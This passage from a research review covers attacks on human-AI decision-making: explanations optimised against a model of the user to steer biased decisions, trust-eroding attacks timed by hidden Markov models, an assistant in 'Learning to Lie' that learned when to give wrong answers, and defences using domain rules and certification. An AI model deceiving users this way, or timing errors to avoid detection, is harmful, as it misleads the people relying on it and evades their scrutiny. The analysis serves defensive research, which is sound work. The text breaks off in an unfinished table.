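The gap ranged from +0.91 for a step-by-step argument with citations to −3.51 for an analogy with equations. Both framings used a neutral tone and visual emphasis. The researchers conclude that the most dangerous explanations imitate an expert, with authoritative evidence and a neutral tone. Their rankings support a role for citations, which appear in four of the ten most trusted framings and none of the ten least trusted, but not for a neutral tone, which appears in six framings in each group.

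The ten least trusted framings all used equations, but the researchers showed equations only in mathematics and logic, where participants had little trust in wrong answers anyway. If the survey used all 126 possible framings equally often, each framing with equations also had at most about 20 ratings of wrong answers, too few for a reliable ranking.

The gap also varied between groups of participants:

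| Participants | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school diploma | 4.37 | 4.63 | −0.26 |
| Some college | 4.53 | 4.72 | −0.19 |
| Bachelor's degree | 4.40 | 4.93 | −0.53 |
| Master's degree | 4.38 | 4.95 | −0.57 |
| Aged 18–24 | 4.49 | 4.62 | −0.13 |
| Aged 55–64 | 4.74 | 5.32 | −0.58 |
| Somewhat trusted AI beforehand | 4.80 | 5.11 | −0.31 |
| Strongly trusted AI beforehand | 4.60 | 5.78 | −1.18 |

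*When AI Persuades* concludes that younger people, less educated people and those who already trusted AI are the most vulnerable. But people with a high school diploma and people with a master's degree trusted wrong answers equally. The gap between trust in right and wrong answers was wider for the master's group because they trusted right answers more. People aged 55 to 64 trusted wrong answers more than the youngest group did. People who strongly trusted AI beforehand lowered their trust the most when the answer was wrong, although the number of ratings suggests there were only about five of them.

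### Why nearly equal trust is a misleading summary

The headline averages cover only the roughly 65% of ratings in which participants said they had relied on the explanation. Across all ratings, trust averaged 4.38 for wrong answers and 4.75 for right ones, a statistically significant difference of 0.37. The headline averages leave out many of the participants who caught an error, because people who know an answer is wrong usually say they relied on their own knowledge. When participants said they had relied on their own knowledge, trust averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

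Even the full average combines opposite results. Participants told right answers from wrong ones fairly well on easy questions and in three of the six fields, but in business and medicine they trusted the wrong answers more than the right ones. The right-answer ratings also cover relatively few questions in mathematics and in social sciences and law, two fields with wide gaps. Giving each field equal weight changes the overall gap to about −0.41.

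The explanations may not have caused the positive gaps. Exam writers choose wrong options to tempt people, so a wrong option in a hard question can look more plausible than the right one. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) used questions chosen because most people got them wrong. Participants agreed with a language model's answer, shown without an explanation, 78.2% of the time when it was wrong and 67.2% when it was right. Fan, Zhang and Yuan had no condition without explanations, so they can't show how much trust the explanations added.

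The proportion of wrong answers matters too. With four options per question, an adviser who is right a quarter of the time does no better than chance. Participants who sensed this would have trusted every answer less, including the right ones, which would bring the two averages closer together. Trust in right answers was only a little above the middle of the scale. If the adviser made only the few errors that a careful attacker would risk, the gap could be wider or narrower.

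Fan, Zhang and Yuan's estimates could understate or overstate the attack's effect in practice. The researchers regard them as a lower bound, because real systems have richer interfaces and people often work under time pressure. But most participants were not specialists, and more than half had no bachelor's degree. A physician judging a medical explanation has knowledge that could weaken the attack.

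Participants rated their trust but never chose an answer, so the experiment doesn't measure reliance or *w*, the chance of abandoning a right answer for wrong advice.

### Explanations computed from a model of the user

In 2024, Li and Yin measured users' decisions in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They altered explanations with much the same gradient method that attackers use on images, but applied it to a model of the user.

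To build this model, Li and Yin showed 42 to 80 people per task 15 cases each, with an AI recommendation and feature scores based on LIME or SHAP, and recorded their decisions. They then trained a small neural network *H* to predict a person's decision from the case *x*, the recommendation *ŷ* and the explanation *e*. It was right 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task. For each new case, they searched for an explanation *e*′ that would make *H* predict the decision they wanted, *d*\*:

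minimise *L*(*H*(*x*, *ŷ*, *e*′), *d*\*), subject to sign(Σ*e*′*ᵢ*) = sign(*ŷ*)

The loss *L* is small when *H* predicts *d*\*. The condition requires the sum of the feature scores to favor the AI's recommendation, so the explanation still seems to support it. The search started from random numbers and never used the AI model, so the resulting scores did not reflect how the AI worked. The attacker needs only a record of how people respond to explanations and the ability to change what appears on the screen.

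Li and Yin tried to make people's decisions unfair to particular groups. New participants saw the same recommendations with either altered explanations or ones from LIME or SHAP. For each task, the researchers compared false positives and false negatives between the two groups of cases. In the task on reoffending, for example, a false positive is a defendant whom the participant expected to reoffend but who did not.

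| Task | AI accuracy | Decision the attacker wanted | Significant increase in unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn over $50,000? | 76% | Yes for men, no for women | False positives |
| Will this defendant reoffend within two years? | 62% | Yes for Black defendants, no for white ones | False positives |
| Is this text biased? | 79% | Yes if it leans Democratic, no if Republican | False negatives |
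| Is this text toxic? | 86% | Yes if the victim is white, no if Black | None at the 5% level |

Since the recommendations were the same, the explanations probably caused the difference. The effect was less consistent than Li and Yin imply when they claim that such explanations "easily" influence people. Three of the eight comparisons (two per task) were significant at the 5% level, and a fourth, on toxic texts, was significant only at the 10% level.

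Participants gave little sign of noticing the alterations. They rated the altered explanations about as useful, transparent and satisfying as the ordinary ones. In an appendix, Li and Yin report an exception on the toxicity task, where people trusted the AI less with altered explanations than with LIME. People were also most accurate on this task without AI help, at an estimated 76%, compared with 54% to 61% on the others. The survey had no question about whether anything looked wrong, so some participants may have had doubts that the ratings did not capture. Ordinary LIME scores also often did not add up in the direction of the recommendation, so an odd explanation would not have stood out.

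Li and Yin also used the method to help people, by choosing the decision most likely to be right as the target. This improved accuracy in three of the four tasks, and people again rated the explanations no differently. Evidently, how useful an explanation feels is a poor test of whether it helps.

### Whether explanations expose errors

Many designers add explanations because they expect them to help people catch mistakes. If a radiologist is told that a scan is suspicious because of a shadow in the upper left, they can check whether the shadow is there, which they couldn't do with only the label "suspicious". *Show me the evidence* (2026) lists explanations as one of the two main ways to reduce over-reliance, the other being to make people consider the evidence for themselves.

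Some recent experiments support this view. In one task in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw explanations were the most likely both to follow correct predictions and to recover from wrong ones. In another task, they recovered from wrong predictions least often, though that difference could be due to chance. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people recognise that an AI was unreliable. People were also more likely to question the AI when its text and visual explanations conflicted.

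Kim and colleagues similarly found that people followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself. One explanation claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America.

These clues come from careless errors, and an attacker can remove them by checking the text for contradictions. Experiments on ordinary mistakes therefore probably overstate how well explanations protect people from an attack. *AI Knows Best?* warns that text and visual explanations can doubly mislead people when both are wrong in the same way.

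Three experiments measured how often people followed advice with and without an explanation that argued for it. The third is *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026).

| Experiment | Followed right advice, without → with explanation | Followed wrong advice, without → with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 67.2% → 78.2% | 78.2% → 82.8% |
| Palod and colleagues | 60.4% → 74.0% | 54.2% → 58.0% |
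| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 69.9% → 74.6% | 60.0% → 62.3% |

In all three studies, explanations made people somewhat more likely to follow right advice and slightly more likely to follow wrong advice, though the increase for wrong advice in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* could easily be due to chance. None of the studies showed that explanations of this kind help people reject wrong advice.

This explains much of the disagreement. In Kim and colleagues' figures, adding an explanation leads to 11 more right decisions per 100 pieces of right advice and about 5 fewer per 100 pieces of wrong advice. Explanations therefore improve overall accuracy as long as the AI is right more than about 30% of the time, and the other two experiments give similar thresholds. But in the cases an attacker has corrupted, the advice is wrong, so explanations only reduce accuracy.

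That loss may be much larger for some users. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people without AI experience who read text explanations switched to wrong suggestions 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with experience. Deceptive arguments from a language model can also mislead people more often than those from a person. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), participants gave the wrong answer 34.7% of the time when a language model argued for it, compared with 28.2% when a human did.

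Explanations that argue both for and against the AI's answer may do better. When Palod and colleagues tested them, acceptance of wrong answers fell seven points to 46.9%, while acceptance of right answers rose to 67.7%. The fall could be chance, because each condition had only 25 people, who each saw four wrong answers. An attacker who controls the explanation could also write weak arguments against the answer.

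In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, links to sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. When there was no explanation, adding links reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and increased agreement with right ones. With both links and an explanation, agreement with wrong answers was 76.9%, so most of the benefit disappeared. People opened a link only about a quarter of the time. The links led to genuine pages, but an attacker might be able to replace these with planted ones.

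An attacker who wants people to ignore good advice may only need to delete the explanation. In the same experiment, people followed the model's correct answers 11 percentage points less often when they came without an explanation, and 28 participants wrote that they had gone against the model because it gave no reasons.

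## Attacks on trust over a series of decisions

People who use the same AI system every day keep adjusting how much they rely on it. An error they notice may cause a wrong decision, but it also makes them less likely to follow its later advice. An attacker who wants a radiologist to miss a particular tumour therefore has to avoid causing obvious errors beforehand, but one who wants the hospital to stop using the software does not.

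An attacker who wants people to believe wrong advice does better with hard cases, while one who wants people to abandon the system does better with easy cases, where anyone can see that the advice is wrong.

### Attacking early or late

Fan and colleagues compare attacks at different points in a series of *n* cases. In their simplest version, the person follows the AI until an attack makes it err, notices the error, and decides every later case alone. If *e*_A is the loss on an attacked case, *e*_M the AI's usual error rate and *e*_H the person's own error rate, the average loss per case is:

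- attack on the first case: (*e*_A + (*n* − 1)*e*_H) / *n*
- attack on the last case: (*e*_A + (*n* − 1)*e*_M) / *n*

The formulas differ only in who decides the other cases. The next table gives the expected number of wrong decisions in ten cases if the attacked case is always decided wrongly.

| Usual error rates | No attack | Attack on first case | Attack on last case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 20%, person 10% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
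| AI 10%, person 20% | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.9 |

Fan and colleagues use the error rates in the top row for their simulations and conclude that the attacker should wait. At those rates, an early attack leaves the person slightly better off than no attack, because they stop relying on a system that is less accurate than they are. When the AI is more accurate than the person, the early attack does more harm. Half of the 1.8 extra errors then come from the attacked case, and half from the nine cases that the person decides alone.

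A second attack immediately after the first has no effect, because the person has stopped following the AI. With the error rates in the top row, attacking the first two cases still causes 1.9 errors. Attacking the last two causes 2.7, slightly fewer than attacking only the last, because the person decides the tenth case alone. Attacking the first and last causes 3.3 if the person decides three cases alone and then follows the AI again. Experiments are needed to find out how soon real people start following the AI again, if they do.

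### Errors that people can see

In 2023, Lu, Li and colleagues tested whether an AI's errors reduce people's reliance on it more when people feel sure of their own answer (*Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*). They trained a classifier to sort photographs of birds into nine categories, such as sparrow and gull, with 96% accuracy. They also asked 179 people to classify some of the photographs without help, and measured confidence by the share who gave the most common answer. They trained a second network to predict from a photograph whether confidence would be high or low, and it was right 87% of the time. An attacker could train such a network without observing the intended victim.

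In the main experiment, people recruited online each classified 26 photographs of birds. For each photograph, they gave an answer, saw the classifier's prediction, and then gave a final answer. The researchers used projected gradient descent to attack 5 of the first 16 photographs. They picked the five at random for some participants, and for others picked those that people were most likely to feel sure about. They also varied whether the false prediction was a random category or the one least like the bird. They did not attack the last ten photographs, which were moderately difficult and which the classifier got right.

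Among the 225 participants with valid data, those who had seen the classifier make errors on birds they felt sure about relied on it less afterwards. Their final answers matched its predictions less often over the last ten photographs (p = 0.031). The effect on trust, which participants rated at the end, was marginal (p = 0.07). How often participants switched to the classifier's prediction after first giving a different answer did not differ significantly. The type of false prediction made no significant difference either. Lu and colleagues suspect that the categories the network treats as least alike don't look least alike to people.

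None of the ten photographs had been attacked, and the classifier was right on all of them, so matching its prediction meant being right. Participants who relied on it less therefore made more mistakes. But the effect was small, and the choice of targets explained only about 2% of the variation in reliance. Some of the effect may also come from participants' first answers, before they saw any advice, because the switching rates did not differ significantly.

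The design probably understates the importance of the target. People felt sure about half of the first 16 photographs, so a random choice of five would include two or three of those. The experiment also had no group without attacks, so it can't show how much the attacks reduced reliance overall. From Lu and colleagues' description, participants apparently got no feedback on their answers and could judge the classifier only against their own opinion. If so, they would usually have missed an error on an unfamiliar bird.

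### Inferring trust from behaviour

Lu and colleagues then designed a program that decides case by case whether to attack. The program can't observe the user's trust, so it infers trust with a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the user is always in one of a few trust states. The model uses one set of probabilities for how the user moves between states, depending on whether the program has attacked the case and how sure the user feels. It uses another for how often a user in each state accepts the advice. The program estimates both sets from records of earlier users.

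Suppose a trusting user accepts 90% of recommendations and a wary one 40%, and the attacker considers the two equally likely. If the user now rejects a recommendation, the chance that they are wary rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or 86%. The program updates its estimate in this way after every decision and then chooses the action with the highest expected value of

*U* = *w*_a*N*_accept + *w*_r*N*_reject − *cN*_attack

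The three *N*s are the numbers of accepted recommendations, rejected recommendations and attacks. In the simulations, the attacker gained 0.5 from each rejection and nothing from each acceptance. Each attack subtracted *c* from the attacker's total, to represent such things as the risk of discovery, and *c* ranged from 0 to 0.3. To keep the computation manageable, the program calculated only two cases ahead.

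Lu and colleagues compared the program with four simple rules: never attack, always attack, attack half the cases at random, and attack whenever the user probably feels sure. They tested it on simulated users modelled on the participants in the bird experiment. When the penalty for each attack was small, the program did about as well as always attacking, and when it was very large, about as well as never attacking. With a moderate penalty, the program beat all four rules.

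They also simulated a population in which half the users were sceptical of all advice and half were willing to follow it. On cases they felt sure about, the willing users rejected 10% of honest recommendations and 80% of attacked ones. On other cases they rejected 20% and 40%. The attacker gained 0.5 per rejection, so attacking a willing user added 0.35 on average when the user felt sure and 0.10 otherwise. After subtracting 0.2 per attack, only attacks on willing users who felt sure gave a net gain. The program again beat the simple rules. But the simulated users responded only to the current case and not to earlier errors, so this test provides little evidence about trust over time.

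A more serious weakness is that the attacker's score counts every rejection as a success, even when the user rightly rejects corrupted advice. If attacks carry no penalty, the attacker scores highest by corrupting all the advice. Users who reject it all then decide as well as they would have without the AI. A program designed to damage decisions would stop attacking once the user had stopped accepting advice, so that the user would reject good advice.

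Some evidence from human behaviour supports the underlying trust model. In *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023), 245 people judged whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year, with AI advice that was right in 15 of 20 cases. A hidden Markov model with three trust states predicted their reliance on the advice better than the alternatives tested. Trust was steadier when wrong answers cost participants more. If this holds in professional work, fewer people may lose trust in the AI after a single error when the stakes are high, but those who do may take longer to regain it.

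### An assistant that learned when to mislead

The timing program was never tested on people, but *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) tested an adaptive attacker on 75 university students, who played a trivia game in 25 teams of three. Each team had an AI assistant, and the students did not know that it would start working against them.

In each of 25 rounds, the students answered a question alone, saw the assistant's answer and discussed the options. Each student then divided influence points among the three students and the assistant, according to whom they believed. The team's score was the total number of points on members with the right answer:

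Score = Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* *A*ᵢⱼ *p*ⱼ

Here *A*ᵢⱼ is the share of points that student *i* gave to member *j*, and *p*ⱼ is 1 if that member was right and 0 otherwise. After each round, the students learned the right answer.

The assistant was right 75% of the time in the first ten rounds. In the last 15, a planning program chose whether it gave a right or a wrong answer. When the program chose a wrong answer and the most accurate student so far was also wrong in that round, the assistant gave that student's answer, so it appeared to confirm the opinion of a good player.

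To plan ahead, the program had to predict how the team would divide its points. Musaffar and colleagues built two versions. The first, called the Beta attacker here, used a formula adapted from earlier research on trust in robots:

*t* ~ Beta(1 + *w*_s*n*_s, 1 + *w*_f*n*_f)

Trust *t* is a number between 0 and 1, drawn from a Beta distribution, whose curve over that range can be bell-like or lopsided. The assistant has been right *n*_s times and wrong *n*_f times, and the weights *w*_s and *w*_f set how strongly people react to successes and failures. Average trust is the distribution's first parameter divided by the sum of its two parameters.

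Suppose a success counts as 1 and a failure as 2. After eight right answers and two wrong ones, the distribution is Beta(9, 5), with an average of 9/14, or 0.64. Another right answer raises this to 10/15, or 0.67, while a wrong one lowers it to 9/16, or 0.56. It then takes four right answers in a row to restore trust to its earlier level. After 95 right answers and five wrong ones, however, average trust is 0.90, and another error lowers it by less than 0.02. In this model, an attacker who waits until the system has a long record of mostly right answers can cause one error with very little loss of trust in the system.

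The second version, the learned attacker, replaced the formula with a small neural network trained on data from the game. The network predicted the division of points using the round number, who was right in the current round, and each member's accuracy over the last five rounds.

### What happened to the teams

Both attackers lowered the teams' average score compared with the honest rounds. The drop was significant for the learned attacker (13 teams, p < 0.01) but not for the Beta attacker (12 teams, p = 0.12). The difference between the two attackers was significant (p < 0.05). Papernotes' *Learning to Lie*, a secondary source that summarizes the later conference version, reports drops of 24% and 15%.

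Poor predictions probably contributed to the Beta attacker's weaker result. Its formula predicted the division of points less accurately than assuming equal shares for all members, while the neural network was the most accurate of the three. But the attackers also differed in their goals and in how far ahead they planned. The learned attacker tried to minimise the team's score and looked five rounds ahead, while the Beta attacker tried to maximise the harm compared with having no assistant and planned to the end of the game. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the trust model. With only 12 teams, a p-value of 0.12 is also no evidence that the Beta attacker was harmless.

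It is also unclear how much of the damage came from good timing. No team kept an honest assistant for all 25 rounds, and none faced an assistant that gave wrong answers at random. The teams also lost a useful adviser when the attack began, which could explain much of the reported damage even if nobody believed a false answer. Average accuracy in the honest rounds was about 42%, according to a breakdown by difficulty that covers 15 teams' worth of rounds. If this is the students' own accuracy, a team that spread its points equally over all four members would have earned about 50% of the available points. Ignoring the assistant completely would have reduced this to 42%, a drop of about 16%.

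The students gave the assistant's answers fewer points as the learned attacker's errors accumulated, but they did not learn to favour their best teammate or discount their worst. Musaffar and colleagues say that this distrust came only after the attack had done significant harm. They also suggest that the attack may have weakened the best player's influence by copying that player's mistakes, in which case it also damaged trust between people.

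According to *Publications of A. K. Musaffar*, the 2025 text was a workshop paper, and the machine-learning conference ICLR accepted a revised version for its main programme in 2026. The new abstract of *Learning to Lie* gives a more favourable account of the psychological model, which "does not lag too far behind" the neural network in predicting how people rate their teammates. Papernotes gives a different trust formula, in which each failure changes trust by a fixed amount. If that is correct, an error lowers trust just as much after a long good record, unlike in the Beta model, and an attacker gains less by waiting. The experiment was too short to show which formula is more accurate.

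### Language models in the same role

Musaffar and colleagues also tested whether language models would divide the points better than the students. They replayed the students' games to four models, giving them everyone's answers, the discussion and the record of who had been right. They left out the questions because the models might have known the answers. Over all 25 rounds, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 scored slightly below the students, and DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly above them.

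All four models scored significantly lower in the attacked rounds, even though their instructions, unlike the students', warned that a teammate might give wrong answers on purpose. The scores of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason step by step before answering, fell the most. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that an early mistake may grow during the reasoning, but they acknowledge that these models also had more room to fall because they had scored highest before the attack. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may do better. The result still suggests that adding a language model to judge the other advisers does not by itself protect a team.

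### Whether frequent attacks limit themselves

Fan and colleagues argue that repeated attacks on human-AI decisions lose their effect, because people stop following a system that keeps making mistakes. In their simulation of ten cases, the most damaging plan used only two attacks, one at the start and one at the end, with clean cases in between so that people would rely on the system again.

This simulation had no human participants, and its result depends heavily on the chosen numbers. Reliance starts at 0.8, and the user stops following the AI when reliance drops below 0.7. In the comparison of two-attack plans, each clean case gets a performance score of 0.7, and reliance moves a fifth of the way towards the latest score. Once reliance is below 0.7, clean performance alone can therefore bring it closer to 0.7 but never up to it, so the user starts following the AI again only if other influences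 in the model raise reliance.

The trivia game supports the general idea, since the students gave the assistant fewer points as its errors accumulated. But the students learned the right answer after every round, whereas an intelligence analyst seldom does and will notice only the errors that contradict something they already know. An attacker who keeps to hard questions could corrupt many answers before the analyst lost confidence. Time pressure also helps the attacker, because people with a tight deadline tend to follow the AI without checking.

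Even when people do stop listening to an AI system, this protects them only from further wrong advice. The hypothetical radiologist from the joint-accuracy formula reads 80% of scans correctly alone and 92% with a sound AI system. If a glaring error made this radiologist ignore the system for the next 100 scans, they would misread about 12 more of them. An attacker who left the radiologist's trust intact would have to corrupt about 32 scans to cause as many extra misreadings. If the radiologist instead became half as willing to change an answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, they would misread about six more scans per 100.

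This harm is also hard to trace to an attacker, because the radiologist makes the extra errors on unaltered scans after the attack has stopped. By then the model performs as well as before, and a technical check would find nothing wrong.

The self-limiting argument therefore holds for an attacker who wants one particular wrong decision, as long as people can see the errors. People lose little or nothing by abandoning a poor system, and with the error rates in Fan and colleagues' simulation they would be better off without it. But the better the system, the more an attacker gains by making people abandon it.

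### Whether trust comes back

Ten correct predictions in a row did not remove the effect of the earlier attacks in the bird experiment. But Lu and colleagues measured reliance over all ten together, so the effect may have been shrinking by the end. In the trivia game, the assistant never became honest again. Neither experiment measured whether people returned to a repaired system after being told about the attack.

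In theory, disclosing an attack could raise trust a great deal. Suppose a system has been right 11 times and wrong five times, as in the attacked part of the bird experiment if the classifier made no other errors. With the illustrative weights used earlier, the Beta formula gives an average trust of 0.52. If users learn that an attacker caused all five errors and that the attack is now impossible, they can leave those errors out, and trust rises to 0.92. Without disclosure, the system would need 120 correct answers in a row to reach 0.92.

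Real users may be less forgiving, because they have learned that someone can corrupt the system and they usually can't check that it has been fixed. An opponent might exploit this by announcing an attack that never happened.

Experiencing attacks seems to make people more careful. Li and colleagues trained people by exposing them to compromised assistants, and over 90% of those who perceived risks reported being more cautious afterwards. This figure is self-reported and excludes people who perceived no risk. Greater caution improves decisions only if people apply it mainly to wrong advice.

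An attack can be disclosed only after it is detected. Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, tested whether language models could tell from records of the same trivia games if the assistant was adversarial. Given ten rounds, the best model was right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Given only one round, models without training for the task classified every assistant as harmless. A model trained on 50 single rounds caught every harmful assistant but also flagged about 18% of the harmless ones. Waiting for three flagged rounds before raising an alarm gave an accuracy of about 78%. The researchers describe the records both as including the right answers and as leaving them out, which matters because errors are much easier to count when the answers are given.

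False alarms could have the same effect as an attack by leading people to stop relying on a sound system. Musaffar, Singh and Bullo leave the effect of such warnings on people's trust to future experiments.

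## Domain knowledge built into the model

Developers can build facts about the field into a system so that it checks its advice before anyone reads it. For example, a stop sign has eight sides, and a tanker can't travel at 60 knots. If an attack makes a classifier give an answer that contradicts such a fact, the system can lower its confidence or change the answer, even if nobody has seen that kind of attack before. Adversarial training is narrower because it prepares a model mainly for the attacks its developers ran. Mumuni and Mumuni (2024) add in *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* that conventional defences can't recognise an illogical prediction.

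### Ways to build knowledge in

| Form of knowledge | Example at sea | What the attacker must also do |
|---|---|---|
| Logical rule | Fishing boats are under 40 metres long | Make the vessel look short |
| Physical limit | A ship can't cover 30 nautical miles in half an hour | Report a track that a ship could follow |
| Named intermediate concepts | The model reports hull shape, masts and nets before it names the type of vessel | Change several features so that they still fit together |
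| Check between sensors | A ship that reports its position by radio should also appear on radar | Deceive both sensors |

Mumuni and Mumuni also describe knowledge graphs, such as the one that Alber and colleagues used to check medical statements. The survey counts what large models have learned from their training text as prior knowledge too. This knowledge is a weaker resource for security because nobody can list it and an attacker may have poisoned it.

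Developers can apply a rule during training, by penalising answers that break it, or they can apply it each time the model is used. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that learn under logical constraints from those that pass their output to a separate reasoning program. A rule used only in training influences what the model learns but is not used to check the model's answer to an altered image.

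### How rules combine with a classifier's output

Few rules hold without exception, and the software that checks them also makes mistakes, so each rule gets a weight. Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, give a formula for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sign is a stop sign. The main classifier answers *s* (1 for yes, 0 for no). Auxiliary models look for simpler features, which can be of two kinds:

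- A sufficient feature settles the question if it is present. If model *i* finds the word "STOP" (*s*ᵢ = 1), the sign is a stop sign.
- A necessary feature has to be there. If model *j* finds no octagon (*s*ⱼ = 0), the sign is not a stop sign.

The probability of the final answer *o* is proportional to

exp( *b*ₒ + *w*·1[*o* = *s*] + Σᵢ *w*ᵢ·1[*s*ᵢ ⇒ *o*] + Σⱼ *w*ⱼ·1[*o* ⇒ *s*ⱼ] ),

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The *w*s are the weights, and *b*ₒ is a starting value for each answer. Dividing the probability of "yes" by that of "no" and taking the natural logarithm gives a simpler sum:

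log-odds = *b* + *w*(2*s* − 1) + Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ − Σⱼ *w*ⱼ(1 − *s*ⱼ)

Here *b* is the difference between the two starting values. The classifier adds its weight for a yes and subtracts it for a no. A sufficient feature adds its weight when present, and a missing necessary feature subtracts its weight. Otherwise, the rules contribute nothing. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, +3 to about 95%, and −3 to about 5%.

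In a hypothetical case, a naval patrol ship approaches a harbour, and an attacker has altered the port's camera feed so that the classifier labels the ship a fishing boat. The port's radar measures the ship's length, and a separate station along the coast measures its speed. Before any evidence arrives, the system assigns equal probability to "fishing boat" and "something else".

| Evidence | Contribution | Total log-odds | Probability of a fishing boat |
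|---|---|---|---|
| The camera shows a fishing boat | +3 | +3 | 0.95 |
| The radar shows a hull too long for one | −2 | +1 | 0.73 |
| The vessel is too fast for one | −2.5 | −1.5 | 0.18 |

Each contribution is the natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio. The camera's +3 means this picture is about 20 times as likely to come from a fishing boat as from another vessel, and the −2.5 means this speed is about one-twelfth as likely for a fishing boat as for another vessel. Adding the numbers is valid only if the sources err independently.

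If the attacker also fakes the radar return so that the hull looks short, the radar's contribution changes from −2 to +2. The total rises to +2.5 and the probability to 0.92, although the speed is still evidence against a fishing boat. If the attacker only jams the radar, so that it gives no reading, the total is +0.5 and the probability 0.62.

Gürel and colleagues' formula would also give the faked return only 0.62. A short hull is necessary for a fishing boat but doesn't prove that a vessel is one, so the formula doesn't count it as supporting evidence. Writing the rule this way is safer if an attacker might control the radar, but it discards useful evidence when the radar return is genuine.

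The camera's weight should also depend on how often attacks occur. A weight of +3 suits a camera that is right 95% of the time. If the port believes that one picture in five is attacked and that the camera is always wrong on those, it should expect the camera to be right only 76% of the time and give it a weight of about +1.2. With the faked radar, the probability is then about 0.67 instead of 0.92.

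### Road signs with and without rules

Gürel and colleagues supplemented a main classifier with models that recognised a sign's shape and contents, and tested the system on 12 types of German road sign. They tried several main classifiers, including one with adversarial training and one trained to withstand patches that cover part of the sign. The perturbations could change each pixel by up to 8 grey levels. The next table gives accuracy without and with the rules.

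| Main classifier | Unaltered signs | Physical attacks on stop signs | Computed perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% → 98.3% | 5% → 87.5% | 43.1% → 71.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 93.7% → 96.8% | 37.5% → 90% | 71.8% → 81.6% |
| Trained against patches | 97.4% → 97.5% | 90% → 100% | 28.8% → 68.0% |

Adding rules to the ordinary classifier worked exactly as well against computed perturbations as adversarial training alone, and the two together worked best. The rules' main advantage was that the same rules helped against both patches and perturbations, whereas training against patches left the classifier weak against perturbations. The rules also recovered some of the accuracy on unaltered signs that the classifier had lost through adversarial training.

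The physical results are less precise than they look. Every accuracy figure is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests that the researchers used as few as 40 images. The improvement from 5% to 87.5% is far too large to be chance, but the 100% figure could easily be a few points too high.

The test also favoured the defender. The system's weights depend on an assumed balance between clean and attacked images, which Gürel and colleagues set to 0.4 for physical attacks, 0.8 for computed perturbations and 0.2 for natural problems such as fog. A defender doesn't know which attack is coming, but they still report gains across 46 attacks with a fixed value of 0.5.

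The white-box attacks also targeted only the main classifier. The shape and content models received the altered image, but the attacker had not designed the alteration to fool them. Gürel and colleagues did train an imitation of the whole system, attack it, and use the resulting images against the original. They report gains with these attacks too, but an attack computed on an imitation is usually weaker than one computed on the real system.

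Their mathematical analysis shows how much depends on this. Suppose there are *n* auxiliary models of each kind. Each finds its evidence with probability *α* when it should and with probability *ε* when it shouldn't. If their errors are independent and the classes are balanced, the accuracy *A* satisfies

*A* ≥ 1 − exp(−2*n*(*α* − *ε*)²),

even if the main classifier is wrong on every attacked image. With *α* at 0.7 and *ε* at 0.4, which describes rather poor models, ten of each kind guarantee 83% and twenty-five guarantee 99%. But models that read the same picture can fail together. If one perturbation fools them all, twenty-five models protect no better than one.

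### Guarantees against any small change

A defence that works against every known attack may fail against a new one. Certification is meant to avoid this by proving that no change to the input below a stated size can alter the model's answer, however the attacker computes that change.

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, worked out such proofs for systems with rules. In their example, one network detects cats, another detects animals, and the system penalises the answer "cat, but not an animal". To make the system report a cat in a picture of a lorry, an attacker has to fool both networks. But if the picture shows a dog, the second network correctly reports an animal, so the rule gives no protection.

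For pictures of primates, Yang and colleagues report certified robustness above 50% even when the attacker could perturb the input to half the networks. They chose those networks at random, while a real attacker would pick the most useful ones. On stock-market news, certified robustness reached almost 100% with every network under attack, but that test limited how far each network's confidence could move rather than how much the text could change. Certification shows that an answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that domain knowledge makes a stable answer more likely to be correct.

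Exact reasoning with many rules takes too long to be practical. *CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead approximates the result with a neural network, so computation grows only in proportion to the number of rules. It weights each sensor model by ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)), where *z* is the model's confidence. The maritime example uses the same log-odds scale.

*CARE* obtains its guarantee by randomized smoothing. The system adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes the most frequent answer. If that answer wins with probability *p*_A and the runner-up has probability *p*_B, no change smaller than

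*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

can reverse the result. Here *σ* is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. With *σ* at 0.5, and probabilities of 90% and 10%, *R* is about 0.64. Certified accuracy is the share of test cases in which the answer is both correct and guaranteed at the stated size.

| Task | Knowledge used | Size of change | Best earlier method | With rules |
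|---|---|---|---|---|
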